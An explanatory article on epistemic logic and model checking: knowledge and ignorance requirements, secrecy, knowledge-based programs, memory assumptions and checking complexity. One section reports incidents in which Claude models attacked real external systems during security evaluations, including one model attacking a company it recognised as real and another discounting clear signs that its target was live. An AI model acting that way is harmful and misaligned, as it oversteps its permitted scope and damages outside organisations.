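# Requirements about what an agent knows or believes, and whether they survive when a model is simplified

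## What does it mean, in logic, for an agent to know something?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with statements about what agents know and believe. An agent is anything that has some but not all of the information about its surroundings, such as a person, a program, a sensor or a computer on a network. Philosophers developed the subject to work out what follows from the claim that somebody knows something. Computer scientists adopted it because many requirements for a system concern what its parts know as well as what they do. For example, a controller should open a valve only if it knows that the tank behind the valve is safe, and an outside vendor should never learn that the tank is unsafe. Engineers can write such requirements as formulas in epistemic logic and use a program called a model checker to test them on a mathematical model of the system. Models of real systems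 are often too large to test directly, so engineers shrink them by merging states, which changes what the agents in the model know.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the formal study of knowledge began with Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, and most of the field still uses an interpretation that goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In Hintikka's account, an agent's information is usually compatible with several ways the world might be, and the agent knows a fact when it holds in all of them. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a man walking through sunny San Francisco with no news of London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every world his information allows, but London is wet in some of those worlds and dry in others, so he knows the weather only in San Francisco. A reliable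 report from London would rule out the worlds that conflict with it, and he would then know more.

It is hard to say which worlds a person's information allows, but much easier for a designed system. The worlds open to such an agent are those in which it would have exactly the information it has now. Several groups of computer scientists independently arrived at this approach in the 1980s. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007) trace that history in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* and credit the 1995 book with making the approach popular.

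### States, and a tank

The *local state* of an agent is everything the model counts as available to that agent at a given moment. For a poker player, it might include the player's cards, the bets so far and whatever the player has gathered about the others' habits. Fagin and colleagues ask whether it should also record that the player had an unhappy childhood, and leave the decision to whoever builds the model, a job they consider more art than science. The choice matters because an agent in the model can know only what its local state supports, including how much of its own past it remembers.

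A *global state* consists of one local state for each agent and one for the environment. The environment includes everything else that matters, such as messages in transit or the terrain a sensor observes.

In a simple example, a tank is either safe or unsafe. A controller, C, has a gauge reading, which is ok, none or alarm. A vendor, V, receives one bit, which is 1 exactly when the reading is alarm. The tank's condition belongs to the environment, the reading is C's whole local state, and the bit is V's. Two conditions, three readings and two bit values give twelve combinations, but only four of these global states can occur.

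| Global state | Tank | C's reading | V's bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | safe | ok | 0 |
| w2 | safe | none | 0 |
| w3 | unsafe | none | 0 |
| w4 | unsafe | alarm | 1 |

The gauge may give no reading, whatever the tank's condition, but any reading it gives is correct. A *reachable state* is a global state that the system can get to from an initial state. Here the system can get from each of the four states to every other, so it doesn't matter which one it starts in. The remaining eight combinations, including an unsafe tank with a reading of ok, are not reachable.

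The system's rules determine which states are reachable. An *interpreted system* is a model that spells those rules out. In *Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems* (Cohen, Dam and colleagues, 2009), each agent has a set of local states, a set of actions, a rule that lists the actions open to it in each local state, and a rule that determines its next local state from its current one and all the agents' actions. The system can move from one global state to another when some permitted combination of the agents' actions takes every local state to its successor. A labelling records which basic facts, such as "the tank is safe", are true in each global state. Fagin and colleagues define the same kind of model more abstractly, as a set of *runs* plus a labelling, where a run is one complete history of the system, a sequence of global states. The rules generate the runs without using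 the labelling, which an analyst adds to have facts to reason about.

### When an agent knows

Two reachable global states are *indistinguishable* to an agent if its local state is the same in both. The definition of knowledge, the truth clause for the operator K_i, then takes one line:

> K_i φ is true in a global state g if and only if φ is true in every reachable state that agent i cannot distinguish from g.

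The formula K_i φ means "agent i knows φ". The example below applies the clause to the tank, where the group of states an agent cannot distinguish from a given state includes that state.

| Present state | C cannot distinguish | V cannot distinguish | K_C safe | K_V unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | w1 | w1, w2, w3 | true | false |
| w2 | w2, w3 | w1, w2, w3 | false | false |
| w3 | w2, w3 | w1, w2, w3 | false | false |
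| w4 | w4 | w4 | false | true |

In w2 the tank is safe and C does not know it, because a silent gauge is also compatible with w3.

The word "reachable" limits this clause to combinations that can actually occur. If the clause ranged over all twelve combinations, C would never know anything about the tank, since every reading would be paired with both conditions. C can infer safety from a reading of ok only because an unsafe tank never produces one. Busard and Pecheur (2012) explain in *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* that the restriction captures the assumption that each agent knows how the whole system behaves.

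The assumption is generous, but it is easier to accept once one sees that an outside observer ascribes the knowledge to C. "C knows that the tank is safe" means that the tank's safety follows from C's local state together with the way the system works. The clause doesn't require C to compute that the tank is safe, or to be able to answer if asked. Fagin and colleagues ascribe knowledge even to wires. A drawback of this definition is that agents in the model know every logical consequence of what they know, which few real reasoners do.

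K_C φ is itself a formula, so it can appear inside another formula. In w1, V does not know whether C knows that the tank is safe, because C knows it in w1 but not in w2. Communication protocols depend on such nested knowledge. In the bit-transmission problem, a standard example in the 1995 book, a sender S repeats a single bit over a line that may lose messages, until it gets an acknowledgement from the receiver R. Once R has the bit, R knows its value. Once S has the acknowledgement, S knows that R knows the value, written K_S K_R (bit = 1) if the bit is 1. S can safely stop only at that point. R never finds out whether the acknowledgement arrived.

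Groups have knowledge too. *Everyone knows* φ when each member of the group knows it. The group has *common knowledge* of φ when everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Drivers need common knowledge of the rule for traffic lights, since a driver who knows the rule but doubts that the others know it will not feel safe at a green light. The group has *distributed knowledge* of φ when its members could deduce φ by pooling what they know. For example, if Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol, then Alice and Charlie have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan. In w4 the unsafe condition of the tank is common knowledge between C and V, because neither of them can confuse w4 with any other reachable state. Pooling never yields anything that C doesn't already know, since C can work out V's bit from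 the reading.

### Knowledge is true, belief may not be

The clause has consequences that somebody might well want to dispute. Every state is indistinguishable from itself, so the present state is always among those that the clause covers, and an agent can never know something false. Further, if two states are indistinguishable to an agent, the clause covers the same group of states in both, so the agent knows exactly the same things in both. It follows that an agent which knows φ also knows that it knows φ, and that an agent which does not know φ knows that it does not. V in w3 does not know that the tank is unsafe. The same holds in w1 and w2, the other states that V considers possible, so V knows that it does not know. In symbols:

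- K_i φ → φ (what an agent knows is true)
- K_i φ → K_i K_i φ (positive introspection)
- ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ (negative introspection)

Together with the closure of knowledge under logical consequence, these principles make up the logic called S5. Negative introspection is the controversial principle, and Hintikka rejected it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an agent may consider possible a situation in which it has learned more than it knows now, but in that situation it would no longer consider the present one possible. The relation between the two situations then holds in only one direction, whereas S5 requires it to hold in both. Fagin and colleagues adopt S5 because it suits most of their applications, without claiming that it is the one true logic of knowledge. Hintikka's objection is much weaker for a machine whose information consists of its local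 state, because having the same local state is symmetric by definition.

Belief needs a weaker logic than knowledge. The usual choice, KD45, keeps both kinds of introspection but replaces the principle that what the agent holds is true with the weaker requirement that the agent never believes a contradiction. Suppose the gauge can stick at ok, so that a fifth state, w5, becomes reachable, in which the tank is unsafe, the reading is ok and the bit is 0. C has the same reading in w1 and w5, so it doesn't know in either state that the tank is safe. But C's designers may have judged a stuck gauge too unlikely to consider, and built C to treat w1 as the only possibility whenever the reading is ok. C then believes in both states that the tank is safe, although this is false in w5. Local states alone no longer determine what the agent believes, because the model must also record which of the indistinguishable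 states the agent treats as possible.

### Adding time

Requirements normally cover a system's entire run, so the logic also needs operators for time. A path is an infinite sequence of global states, each following from the one before by the system's rules. AG φ ("always, on every path") is true in a state if φ holds in every state on every path that starts there. AF φ ("eventually, on every path") is true if every such path reaches a state where φ holds. For instance, AF K_V unsafe would require every path of the tank system to pass through w4. A single path that moved between w1 and w2 forever would make it false.

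A logic with operators for both time and knowledge is a *temporal-epistemic logic*. CTLK, which has the operators AG, AF and K_i, treats time as branching into many possible futures. Others, such as KLTL, describe one run at a time. An example from Cohen and colleagues that combines both kinds of operator, AG(i sent m to j → AF K_i K_j (i sent m to j)), means that whenever agent i sends j a message, i will eventually know that j knows i sent it.

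The two wishes about the tank now become:

- R1: AG(reading ok → K_C safe)
- R2: AG ¬K_V unsafe

R1 is true. In w1 the reading is ok, and C knows that the tank is safe because C can tell w1 apart from every other state. In w2, w3 and w4 the reading is not ok, so the condition does not apply and the implication holds trivially. The part inside AG is therefore true in all four reachable states.

R2 is an *ignorance requirement*, a requirement that an agent does not know something. Secrecy and anonymity requirements are also of this kind. In w1 and w2 the tank is safe, so V cannot know that it is unsafe. In w3 the tank is unsafe, but V has the bit 0 and cannot exclude w1 or w2, so V still does not know. In w4 the tank is unsafe and the bit is 1. No other reachable state gives V that bit, so V knows that the tank is unsafe. One such reachable state is enough to make R2 false, and the system can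 reach w4 from every state, so R2 is false in all four. The bit carries only the gauge's reading, and V's knowledge comes from combining it with the fact that the gauge raises no false alarms.

A *model checker* does this kind of evaluation automatically. It takes a finite description of a system and a formula, searches all the reachable states, and reports whether the formula holds. If the formula fails, it normally returns a counterexample, an execution that shows why. *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine Failures* (2017) describes MCK, a model checker for knowledge that takes a program as input and generates the interpreted system from it. Lomuscio and Penczek name MCK and MCMAS as the two main tools of their time that handled knowledge using binary decision diagrams, a compact way to encode large sets of states without listing each one.

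Compactness matters because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the description. A popular test case is the protocol of the dining cryptographers, in which either one of the cryptographers or the US National Security Agency has paid anonymously for their dinner. Each cryptographer tosses a coin that only they and one neighbour can see, then announces whether the two coins in view match. A cryptographer who paid announces the opposite of the truth. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the diners paid. In that case, the protocol requires that a diner who did not pay comes to know that one of the others did, but not which one. Lomuscio and Penczek report that model checkers could verify this for eight or more cryptographers, on models with about 10^36 states.

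### Why one run is not enough

A perfect recording of one run of the tank system, showing the condition of the tank, the reading and the bit at every moment, does not settle whether C knows that the tank is safe whenever the reading is ok. Suppose the recorded run only moves between w1 and w2. The same run is possible in the original system and in the system whose gauge can stick. C does know in the original system, so R1 is true there. R1 is false in the system whose gauge can stick, because w5 is reachable, even though this run never goes there, and so C does not know.

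An extra reachable state can also turn a requirement from false to true. If the gauge is less reliable and sometimes raises a false alarm, a state with a safe tank, a reading of alarm and a bit of 1 becomes reachable. V in w4 can then no longer be sure that the tank is unsafe, so the secret is kept and R2 holds.

Fagin and colleagues observe that, in their linear-time setting, the truth of a purely temporal formula depends only on the run and not on the system around it. For example, the run alone determines whether the bit is ever 1 in that run. Knowledge, by contrast, depends on the whole set of reachable states, including states the system never visits in that run.

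This also makes it harder to explain why a requirement fails. Busard and Pecheur imagine that Alice picks a number between 10 and 100 and that Bob, who wants to find out whether it is prime, may ask her three times whether some other number divides it. The requirement is that on every path Bob eventually knows the answer, AF(K_Bob prime ∨ K_Bob ¬prime), and it fails. Suppose the number is 19, and Bob asks about 2, 3 and 5 and hears "no" each time. A standard model checker would return only that path, which doesn't show why Bob still doesn't know the answer. He doesn't know because he would have heard the same answers if the number were 49, which is not prime. An adequate counterexample therefore has to branch. For each state on the path, it must include another reachable state that Bob cannot distinguish from it and in which the answer is different, along with a route from an initial state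 to prove that the system can get there. Busard and Pecheur extended the model checker NuSMV to produce such counterexamples, and warn that the trees can become very large when the formula is deeply nested.

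## Which requirements need to mention knowledge, and which are really about actions?

Requirements about knowledge are harder to check than requirements about actions alone, so engineers have good reason to avoid the knowledge operator K_i when they can. They often can, because an agent that always acts correctly must already have the knowledge its actions require. But no requirement on actions is enough to guarantee that an agent does not learn a particular fact.

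### Five forms of requirement

Most requirements about knowledge take one of the forms below. C_G φ means that φ is common knowledge in the group G.

| Requirement | Formula | Example | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only if you know | AG(act → K_i φ) | The controller opens the valve only if it knows that the tank is safe. | positive |
| Come to know | AG(φ → AF K_i φ) | Once a message has arrived, its sender eventually knows that it has. | positive |
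| Never learn | AG ¬K_i φ | The vendor never knows that the tank is unsafe. | negative |
| Know that another knows | AG(act → K_i K_j φ) | The sender stops only if it knows that the receiver knows the bit. | positive |
| Act together | AG(act → C_G φ) | The members of a group fire only if it is common knowledge that the order came. | positive |

K is positive in a formula if it stands under an even number of negations (including zero), and negative if it stands under an odd number. The left side of an arrow counts as a negation, because A → B means ¬A ∨ B. K can therefore be negative in a requirement that has no explicit negation. For example, "Close the valve whenever you know that the tank is unsafe" becomes AG(K_C unsafe → close), where K is negative. A designer could satisfy this requirement by making sure that the controller never learns that the tank is unsafe.

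It matters whether a requirement asserts or denies knowledge, because K_i φ means that φ holds in every state agent i cannot distinguish from the present one. If φ is a basic fact, adding more such states can make K_i φ false, and so ¬K_i φ true, but never the reverse. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, show both effects in rock paper scissors, where each player sees only their own move and the outcome. In the standard game, a player who loses with rock knows that the opponent chose paper and that scissors would have won. A variant adds a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock then cannot tell whether scissors or paper would have won. The positive requirement that losers know what would have won therefore holds in the standard game and fails in the variant.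 The negative requirement that a player never learns, except from a draw, that the opponent chose rock fails in the standard game and holds in the variant.

Some requirements contain K with both signs. *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (2026) describes a definition of an agent's secret as a fact that the agent knows and no other agent does. For two agents a and b, this is K_a φ ∧ ¬K_b φ. In state w1 of the tank system, for example, the safety of the tank is the controller's secret. The requirements for the dining cryptographers also need both signs, since the protocol must reveal one fact and hide another.

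The come-to-know form needs care when a fact can stop being true. If the tank is briefly unsafe and then becomes safe, the controller can no longer come to know that it is unsafe, because nobody can know something false. The requirement should be about a fact that stays true once it is true, such as "the tank has been unsafe at some point".

### When the right actions guarantee the knowledge

A bank wants its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough credit. One day a machine loses its connection to the bank, and it turns away Alice, who has plenty of money. The bank's rule was only about her account, yet the machine cannot be sure of following it unless it knows the state of the account. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, uses this example to introduce a principle that he calls *knowledge of preconditions*:

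If φ is true whenever agent i performs an action, and i's local state determines whether i performs it, then i knows φ whenever i performs it.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose that i performs the action in a state g without knowing φ. By the truth clause for K_i, there is a reachable state g′ that i cannot distinguish from g and in which φ is false. The agent's local state is the same in both, and the local state determines whether it performs the action, so it also performs the action in g′. This contradicts the assumption, since φ is false in g′.

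In the tank system, suppose the controller opens the valve in w2, where the tank is safe and the gauge is silent. The gauge is also silent in w3, so the controller opens the valve there too, although the tank is unsafe. So a controller that opens the valve only when the tank is safe can open it only when the reading is ok, which is exactly when it knows the tank is safe.

If the controller's local state determines whether it performs open, then AG(open → safe) implies AG(open → K_C safe). The converse also holds, since whatever the controller knows is true. The two requirements are therefore equivalent for any such action, and an engineer can check the simpler one with a model checker that has no knowledge operator.

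The condition about the local state is necessary. Suppose a mechanical lock keeps the valve shut whenever the tank is unsafe, and the controller tries to open it whenever the gauge is silent. The valve then opens in w2 and not in w3. It opens only when the tank is safe, but the controller does not know that the tank is safe, because whether the valve opens depends partly on the lock. Moses notes that his theorem also does not cover asynchronous systems, in which agents do not control when they get to move, though he mentions variants that cover them.

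The principle leaves open how an agent gets the knowledge, which can differ a lot between systems. Moses imagines four agents in a row, each with a number, where the first must print the largest number and nothing else. The first agent has 75 and hears from its neighbour that the neighbour has 100. This message is enough if each agent, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, but not if the agents only report their own numbers. Even all four numbers are not enough if the first agent can't rule out a longer row. With a clock and reliable messages, the first agent can also learn the maximum by waiting until any larger number would have arrived. In every correct design, though, the agent knows the maximum when it prints it.

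Nested knowledge follows in the same way when agents must act in order. Suppose agent 1 may act only if φ is true, and agent 2 may act only after agent 1. Agent 1 knows φ when it acts. Agent 2 must know that agent 1 has acted, so it knows that agent 1 knows φ. Each further agent adds another layer. Moses's proof assumes that φ stays true once it becomes true and that each agent remembers having acted, which takes one bit of memory.

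Agents that act at the same moment need common knowledge. In the firing squad problem, all members of a group must fire simultaneously, and only after at least one of them has received a "go" message. Since agent 1 fires only after a "go", it knows about the "go" when it fires. Agent 2 fires only when agent 1 does, so agent 1 knows about the "go" whenever agent 2 fires. By the principle, agent 2 then knows that agent 1 knows. The same step can be repeated for any agents and to any depth, so the "go" is common knowledge when they fire. Moses adds that in some systems agents can never attain common knowledge, so under a correct protocol they never fire.

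A requirement that an agent come to know something sometimes follows from requirements about its actions too. If a controller must eventually sound a siren after every leak, and may sound it only after a leak, then after every leak it will eventually know that there has been one. This works only for agents that must act on the information.

### Why ignorance does not follow from actions

R2 (AG ¬K_V unsafe) holds in the tank system whose gauge sometimes raises a false alarm. If an engineer repairs the gauge, every run of the repaired system was already possible before, so any requirement that each old run satisfied individually still holds. But R2 fails, because the repair removed the runs that had left the vendor in doubt.

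A similar argument applies to any requirement that one can check run by run, provided the agent has a clock. If a run satisfies the requirement, so does a system that can produce only that run. In that system, the agent knows the time and could be in only one state at each moment, so it knows everything that is true at that moment. Requirements of this kind can therefore guarantee ignorance only of facts that are never true.

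Secrecy therefore needs a definition that compares runs. In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill call one agent's secrecy *total* if a second agent can never rule out any of the first agent's local states. Equivalently, the second agent never knows any fact that depends on the first agent's state. They consider this too strong for almost any real system. If everybody knows the time, an observer can rule out all the states that occur only at other times. They therefore also define weaker kinds of secrecy, including one that protects only a chosen part of the information. This kind is useful for the tank with false alarms. The controller does not have total secrecy, because the vendor's bit reveals whether the controller's reading is alarm, but the vendor never learns anything about the condition of the tank. Their *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* uses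 the logic of knowledge to define anonymity.

These definitions cover only what the observer can be certain of. Under them, a vendor who is 99% sure that the tank is unsafe doesn't know it, so a requirement that rules out such near-certainty has to be about probabilistic belief.

### Knowing why

There are also positive requirements that no requirement on actions can replace. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) describes a simplified hiring system. In each round, an applicant applies with a certain profession and gender, and a recruiter independently picks a preferred combination. The applicant gets an offer if the two match. In one version the applicant sees the recruiter's preference afterwards, and in the other the preference stays hidden. Both versions have the same runs, so they satisfy the same requirements on actions. But only the version that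 reveals the preference lets a rejected applicant know what would have led to an offer.

Finkbeiner and Siber write this requirement in KLTL, the linear-time logic of knowledge, extended with an operator for "what would have happened if". The symbol □ means "always" along a run:

> □(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

The large ⋁ means that what follows holds for at least one pair of attributes α and β. The formula (α ∧ β) ◇→ offer means that the applicant might have received an offer with those attributes. Its truth depends on the runs where the applicant has those attributes that are most similar to the actual run. So whenever there is no offer, there must be a pair of attributes that the applicant knows could have led to one.

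If K_a stands before the ⋁, the applicant needs to know only that some other combination would have worked, not which one. The version with the hidden preference can satisfy this weaker requirement. An applicant can also do little with the advice to have a different gender, so Finkbeiner and Siber's logic lets the modeller exclude such alternatives separately for each agent.

A *hyperproperty* is a property of a whole set of runs. Finkbeiner and Siber translate their formulas into a logic that can compare moments in different runs. K_a φ becomes the claim that φ is true now in every run that has looked the same to the applicant so far. They also use the translation to prove that a program can check such requirements on any finite model. The target logic is strictly more expressive than KLTL, which cannot compare two runs at an unlimited number of moments.

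Explaining an outcome to one person can reveal information about another. Finkbeiner and colleagues study an auction in which the price falls step by step and the first bidder wins. They want a losing bidder to know which of their own actions caused the loss, and they also want Bidder 1 never to know that Bidder 2 is bidding, □¬K_1(bid_2). Showing bidders only their own bids keeps the auction private but does not explain losses, while showing them all bids explains losses but is not private. With three or more bidders, announcing when the first bid arrives without naming the bidder meets both requirements. With two bidders, the announcement violates privacy because a bidder who hears it and has not bid knows that the other has.

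The privacy formula only prevents Bidder 1 from learning that Bidder 2 is bidding. It allows Bidder 1 to know that Bidder 2 has not bid yet, which Bidder 1 does know while the auction is open and there has been no announcement. A designer who wants to hide both facts must add □¬K_1(¬bid_2), which the auction with the announcement does not satisfy.

### Programs that test for knowledge

Designers can also put knowledge into the program itself. A *knowledge-based program* looks like an ordinary program, but its tests can be formulas about what the agent knows:

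> if K_C safe then open, else wait

A computer cannot run this program directly, because the test depends on states other than the current one. To implement it, someone has to replace the test with a condition on the controller's own variables that is true in exactly the same reachable states. For the tank, "the reading is ok" works, as long as opening the valve does not change which states are reachable.

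The choice of condition can change what the agent knows, because knowledge depends on which states the finished program can reach. Suppose a bit starts at 0 and only one agent can set it to 1. The program "if you know that the bit will never be 1, set it to 1" has no implementation. If the agent ever sets the bit, the test is false when it does so, and if it never sets the bit, the test is always true and the program requires it to act. The program "if you know that the bit will be 1 at some point, set it to 1" has at least two implementations. The agent can set the bit at once, which makes the test true, or never set it, which makes the test false. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) deals with programs that have exactly one implementation. Their tests contain no temporal operators, and the agents always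 know the time.

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010), in *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols*, find implementations by trial and error. A person proposes a condition, and the model checker tests whether it is equivalent to the knowledge formula. If it is not, the person uses the counterexample to improve the condition. Huang and van der Meyden automated this search by extending the model checker MCK, and describe the result as the first practical tool of its kind. An equivalence contains the knowledge operator K both positively and negatively, so checking an implementation means checking for ignorance as well as knowledge.

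Comparing a protocol with a knowledge-based program can also show that agents wait longer than they need to. Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, used MCK to study protocols in which agents must agree on a value at the same moment even though some of them may crash. In the knowledge-based program, an agent waits until the working agents have, roughly, common knowledge that some agent started with a particular value, and then chooses the lowest such value. In a textbook protocol called FloodSet, every agent repeatedly broadcasts all the values it has seen, and the agents decide after t + 1 rounds, where t is the largest number that may crash. With three agents, of which two may crash, FloodSet takes three rounds, but MCK showed that the agents already have the necessary knowledge after two. FloodSet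 met every requirement on the agents' actions, so checking those requirements alone would not have revealed the extra round.

Moses describes another agreement protocol, in which agents may decide at different times. Researchers derived it by using his principle twice. They first settled on the rule that an agent decides 0 once it knows that some agent started with 0. They then asked when an agent can safely decide 1, and found that, roughly, it must know that nobody knows of a 0. This condition about ignorance comes from the first rule, which already makes knowledge a sufficient condition for an action, so the example doesn't show that ignorance follows from requirements about actions alone.

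The tests also make these programs sensitive to changes elsewhere in a system. If a designer rules out some initial states, the agents may know more, and tests that used to be false can become true. Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* discusses Sanders's related observation that knowledge-based programs lack a monotonicity property that ordinary programs have.

### Acting on a false belief

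An agent that must act only on what it knows can break this requirement even if it reasons flawlessly, because its beliefs may be false. A recent case shows why it matters whether a requirement refers to knowledge or belief. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which versions of Claude, the company's AI model, broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. In September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

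Two requirements that one might place on such a model are:

- AG(attack → K_i simulated)
- AG(attack → B_i simulated), where B_i stands for belief

The models violated the requirement about knowledge, because their targets were real and so they could not have known that the targets were simulated. They might still have satisfied the requirement about belief. In July, Anthropic thought that the models had attacked because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September because the explanation had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

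Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming this was part of the exercise, so it did not meet the requirement about belief either. Another model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case to judge. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of these to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the target was real, the model acknowledged this possibility more often but behaved much as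 before. It gave up its original plan only when the record stated outright that the target was live on the public internet. So even if the model believed it was in a simulation, its behaviour does not seem to have depended much on that belief.

Anthropic mainly criticizes the model for reading the evidence in a biased way. Neither requirement covers this fault. A requirement that beliefs rest on adequate evidence would cover it, and some specifications for software agents include one.

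The requirement about knowledge is easier to secure because engineers don't have to change the model. If the test network has no connection to the internet, no state with a real target is reachable, so the model knows, in the sense of the truth clause, that its target is simulated. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened on an isolated network. But if a faulty connection is possible and the model can't tell it from a simulation, the model never knows that its target is simulated and can meet the requirement only by never attacking.

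## How much does the agent remember, and what does checking its knowledge cost?

In the tank system, the controller C has only the current reading in its local state, so it loses each reading when the next one arrives. A real controller might keep a log. The truth clause for K_i applies in both cases, but the agent may know different things, and the computation needed to check what it knows can differ greatly.

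### Three assumptions about memory

Tools for checking knowledge usually start from what an agent observes in each state, and build its local state from an assumption about memory. In their work on knowledge-based programs, Huang and van der Meyden define three such assumptions. If O_i(s) is what agent i observes in state s, and a run passes through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, the agent's local state at time m is one of the following:

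- Current observation: O_i(s_m)
- Clock: (m, O_i(s_m))
- Synchronous perfect recall: O_i(s_0), O_i(s_1), …, O_i(s_m)

"Synchronous" means that the agent notices every step, so it can tell the time from the length of its history. In asynchronous perfect recall, the agent does not notice steps that leave its observation unchanged, so it cannot distinguish the history "ok, ok, none" from "ok, none".

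Suppose the tank's condition cannot change. At time 0 the tank is safe and the gauge reads ok (w1). At time 1 the gauge falls silent (w2).

| Assumption | C's local state at time 1 | Does C know that the tank is safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | none | no |
| Clock | (1, none) | no |
| Perfect recall | ok, none | yes |

A controller that sees only the silent gauge cannot exclude w3, where the tank is unsafe. Knowing the time doesn't help, because the system could also be in w3 at time 1. With perfect recall, C can exclude w3 because it remembers the earlier reading ok, which only a safe tank produces.

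A clock helps when the time itself carries information. If every tank is safe on delivery and stays safe for at least an hour, a controller with a clock knows 30 minutes after delivery that the tank is safe, even if the gauge has sent no signal. *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, a 2011 paper by Huang and van der Meyden, studies the assumption that agents have a clock because many systems have one and use it in their protocols, for example for timeouts.

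Perfect recall suits agents that learn by combining observations. *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) illustrates this with a puzzle about six coins. One of the first five is false, and is either lighter or heavier than the others. The agent can use a balance twice to find it. It weighs coins 1 and 2 against coins 5 and 6, and the first pair is lighter, so either coin 1 or coin 2 is light, or coin 5 is heavy. The agent then weighs coin 1 against coin 2. If they balance, coin 5 is the false one. An agent that remembered only the second result could not identify the false coin.

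An engineer can also model an intermediate amount of memory. For example, if a controller stores its last two readings, the model can include both in what the controller currently observes.

### Which assumption is the cautious one?

More memory lets an agent tell more situations apart, so it can add to what the agent knows about basic facts but never reduce it, as long as the system behaves the same way whatever the agent remembers. For a requirement that an agent know something, the cautious choice is therefore to assume that the agent has only its current observation. If C can tell from the present reading alone that the tank is safe, it also knows this when it has a clock or a log.

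Perfect recall is the cautious assumption for a requirement that an agent must not know something. Suppose the gauge that sometimes raises a false alarm never does so twice in a row, and the tank's condition cannot change. A vendor V that sees only its current bit never knows that the tank is unsafe, because any single alarm might be false. But if V remembers two alarms in a row, it knows that at least one was genuine, and therefore that the tank is unsafe. So R2, the requirement that V never knows the tank is unsafe, holds under current observation but fails under perfect recall. Designers seldom control whether an outsider takes notes, so they should check R2 under perfect recall.

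When K appears both positively and negatively in a requirement, no single assumption about memory is cautious for every agent. For K_C ¬K_V unsafe, for instance, the cautious choice is to assume that C remembers as little as possible and V as much as possible. The dining cryptographers' requirement is easier because an engineer can split it into what a diner must learn and what the diner must not, and check each part under its own assumption.

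Cautious assumptions about memory can also lead an engineer to reject a good design. A controller with a log may satisfy a requirement that fails under current observation. A vendor with no memory may be harmless even though R2 fails under perfect recall.

### Labelling the states

Under current observation, a model checker can evaluate a formula by working out in which states each of its parts is true, starting with the smallest. First it finds the reachable states, by starting from the initial states and adding successors until nothing new appears. To find where K_i φ is true, it then takes three steps, which Lomuscio and Penczek give as part of a procedure for the whole of CTLK:

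1. Find the states where φ is false.
2. Add every state that agent i cannot distinguish from one of them.
3. Remove all of these from the reachable states. K_i φ is true in the states that are left.

For R1, AG(reading ok → K_C safe), the calculation runs as follows in the original tank system.

| What the checker computes | States |
|---|---|
| "safe" is false | w3, w4 |
| C cannot distinguish the state from one of these | w2, w3, w4 |
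| K_C safe | w1 |
| reading ok → K_C safe | w1, w2, w3, w4 |
| AG(reading ok → K_C safe) | w1, w2, w3, w4 |

The checker adds w2 in the second row because C has the same reading there as in w3. For the last row, it removes every state from which the system can reach a violation of the implication. There are no violations, so all four states remain, including whichever one the system starts in, and R1 holds.

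If the gauge can stick at ok, w5 joins the first row, and w1 and w5 join the second. That leaves no state where K_C safe is true, so R1 fails.

Checking common knowledge takes a loop instead of a single pass. To find the states where C and V have common knowledge that the tank is unsafe, the checker starts with the states where the tank is unsafe, w3 and w4. It removes any state that C or V cannot distinguish from a state outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here it removes w3, because C cannot distinguish it from w2, and keeps w4.

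Shilov and Garanina show that this procedure takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, even with common knowledge. The size of the model here includes its states, its transitions and its pairs of indistinguishable states. Their proof uses the fact that the indistinguishability relation works like another kind of transition, so the checker can treat "in every state agent i cannot distinguish from this one" much like "in every next state".

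### What memory costs

The labelling procedure needs a finite list of global states. With a clock or perfect recall, the local state includes the time or the history, so even the tank system has infinitely many global states. Checking is often still possible, but it takes more computation. The table gives complexity results for CTLK from *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2019), which apply to models that list every state and transition explicitly.

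| Memory | Without common knowledge | With common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Clock | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall | PSPACE-complete for one agent's knowledge; rises steeply with nesting | undecidable |

A program can solve a PSPACE problem using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The hardest of these problems are called PSPACE-complete, and every known method for them can take exponential time.

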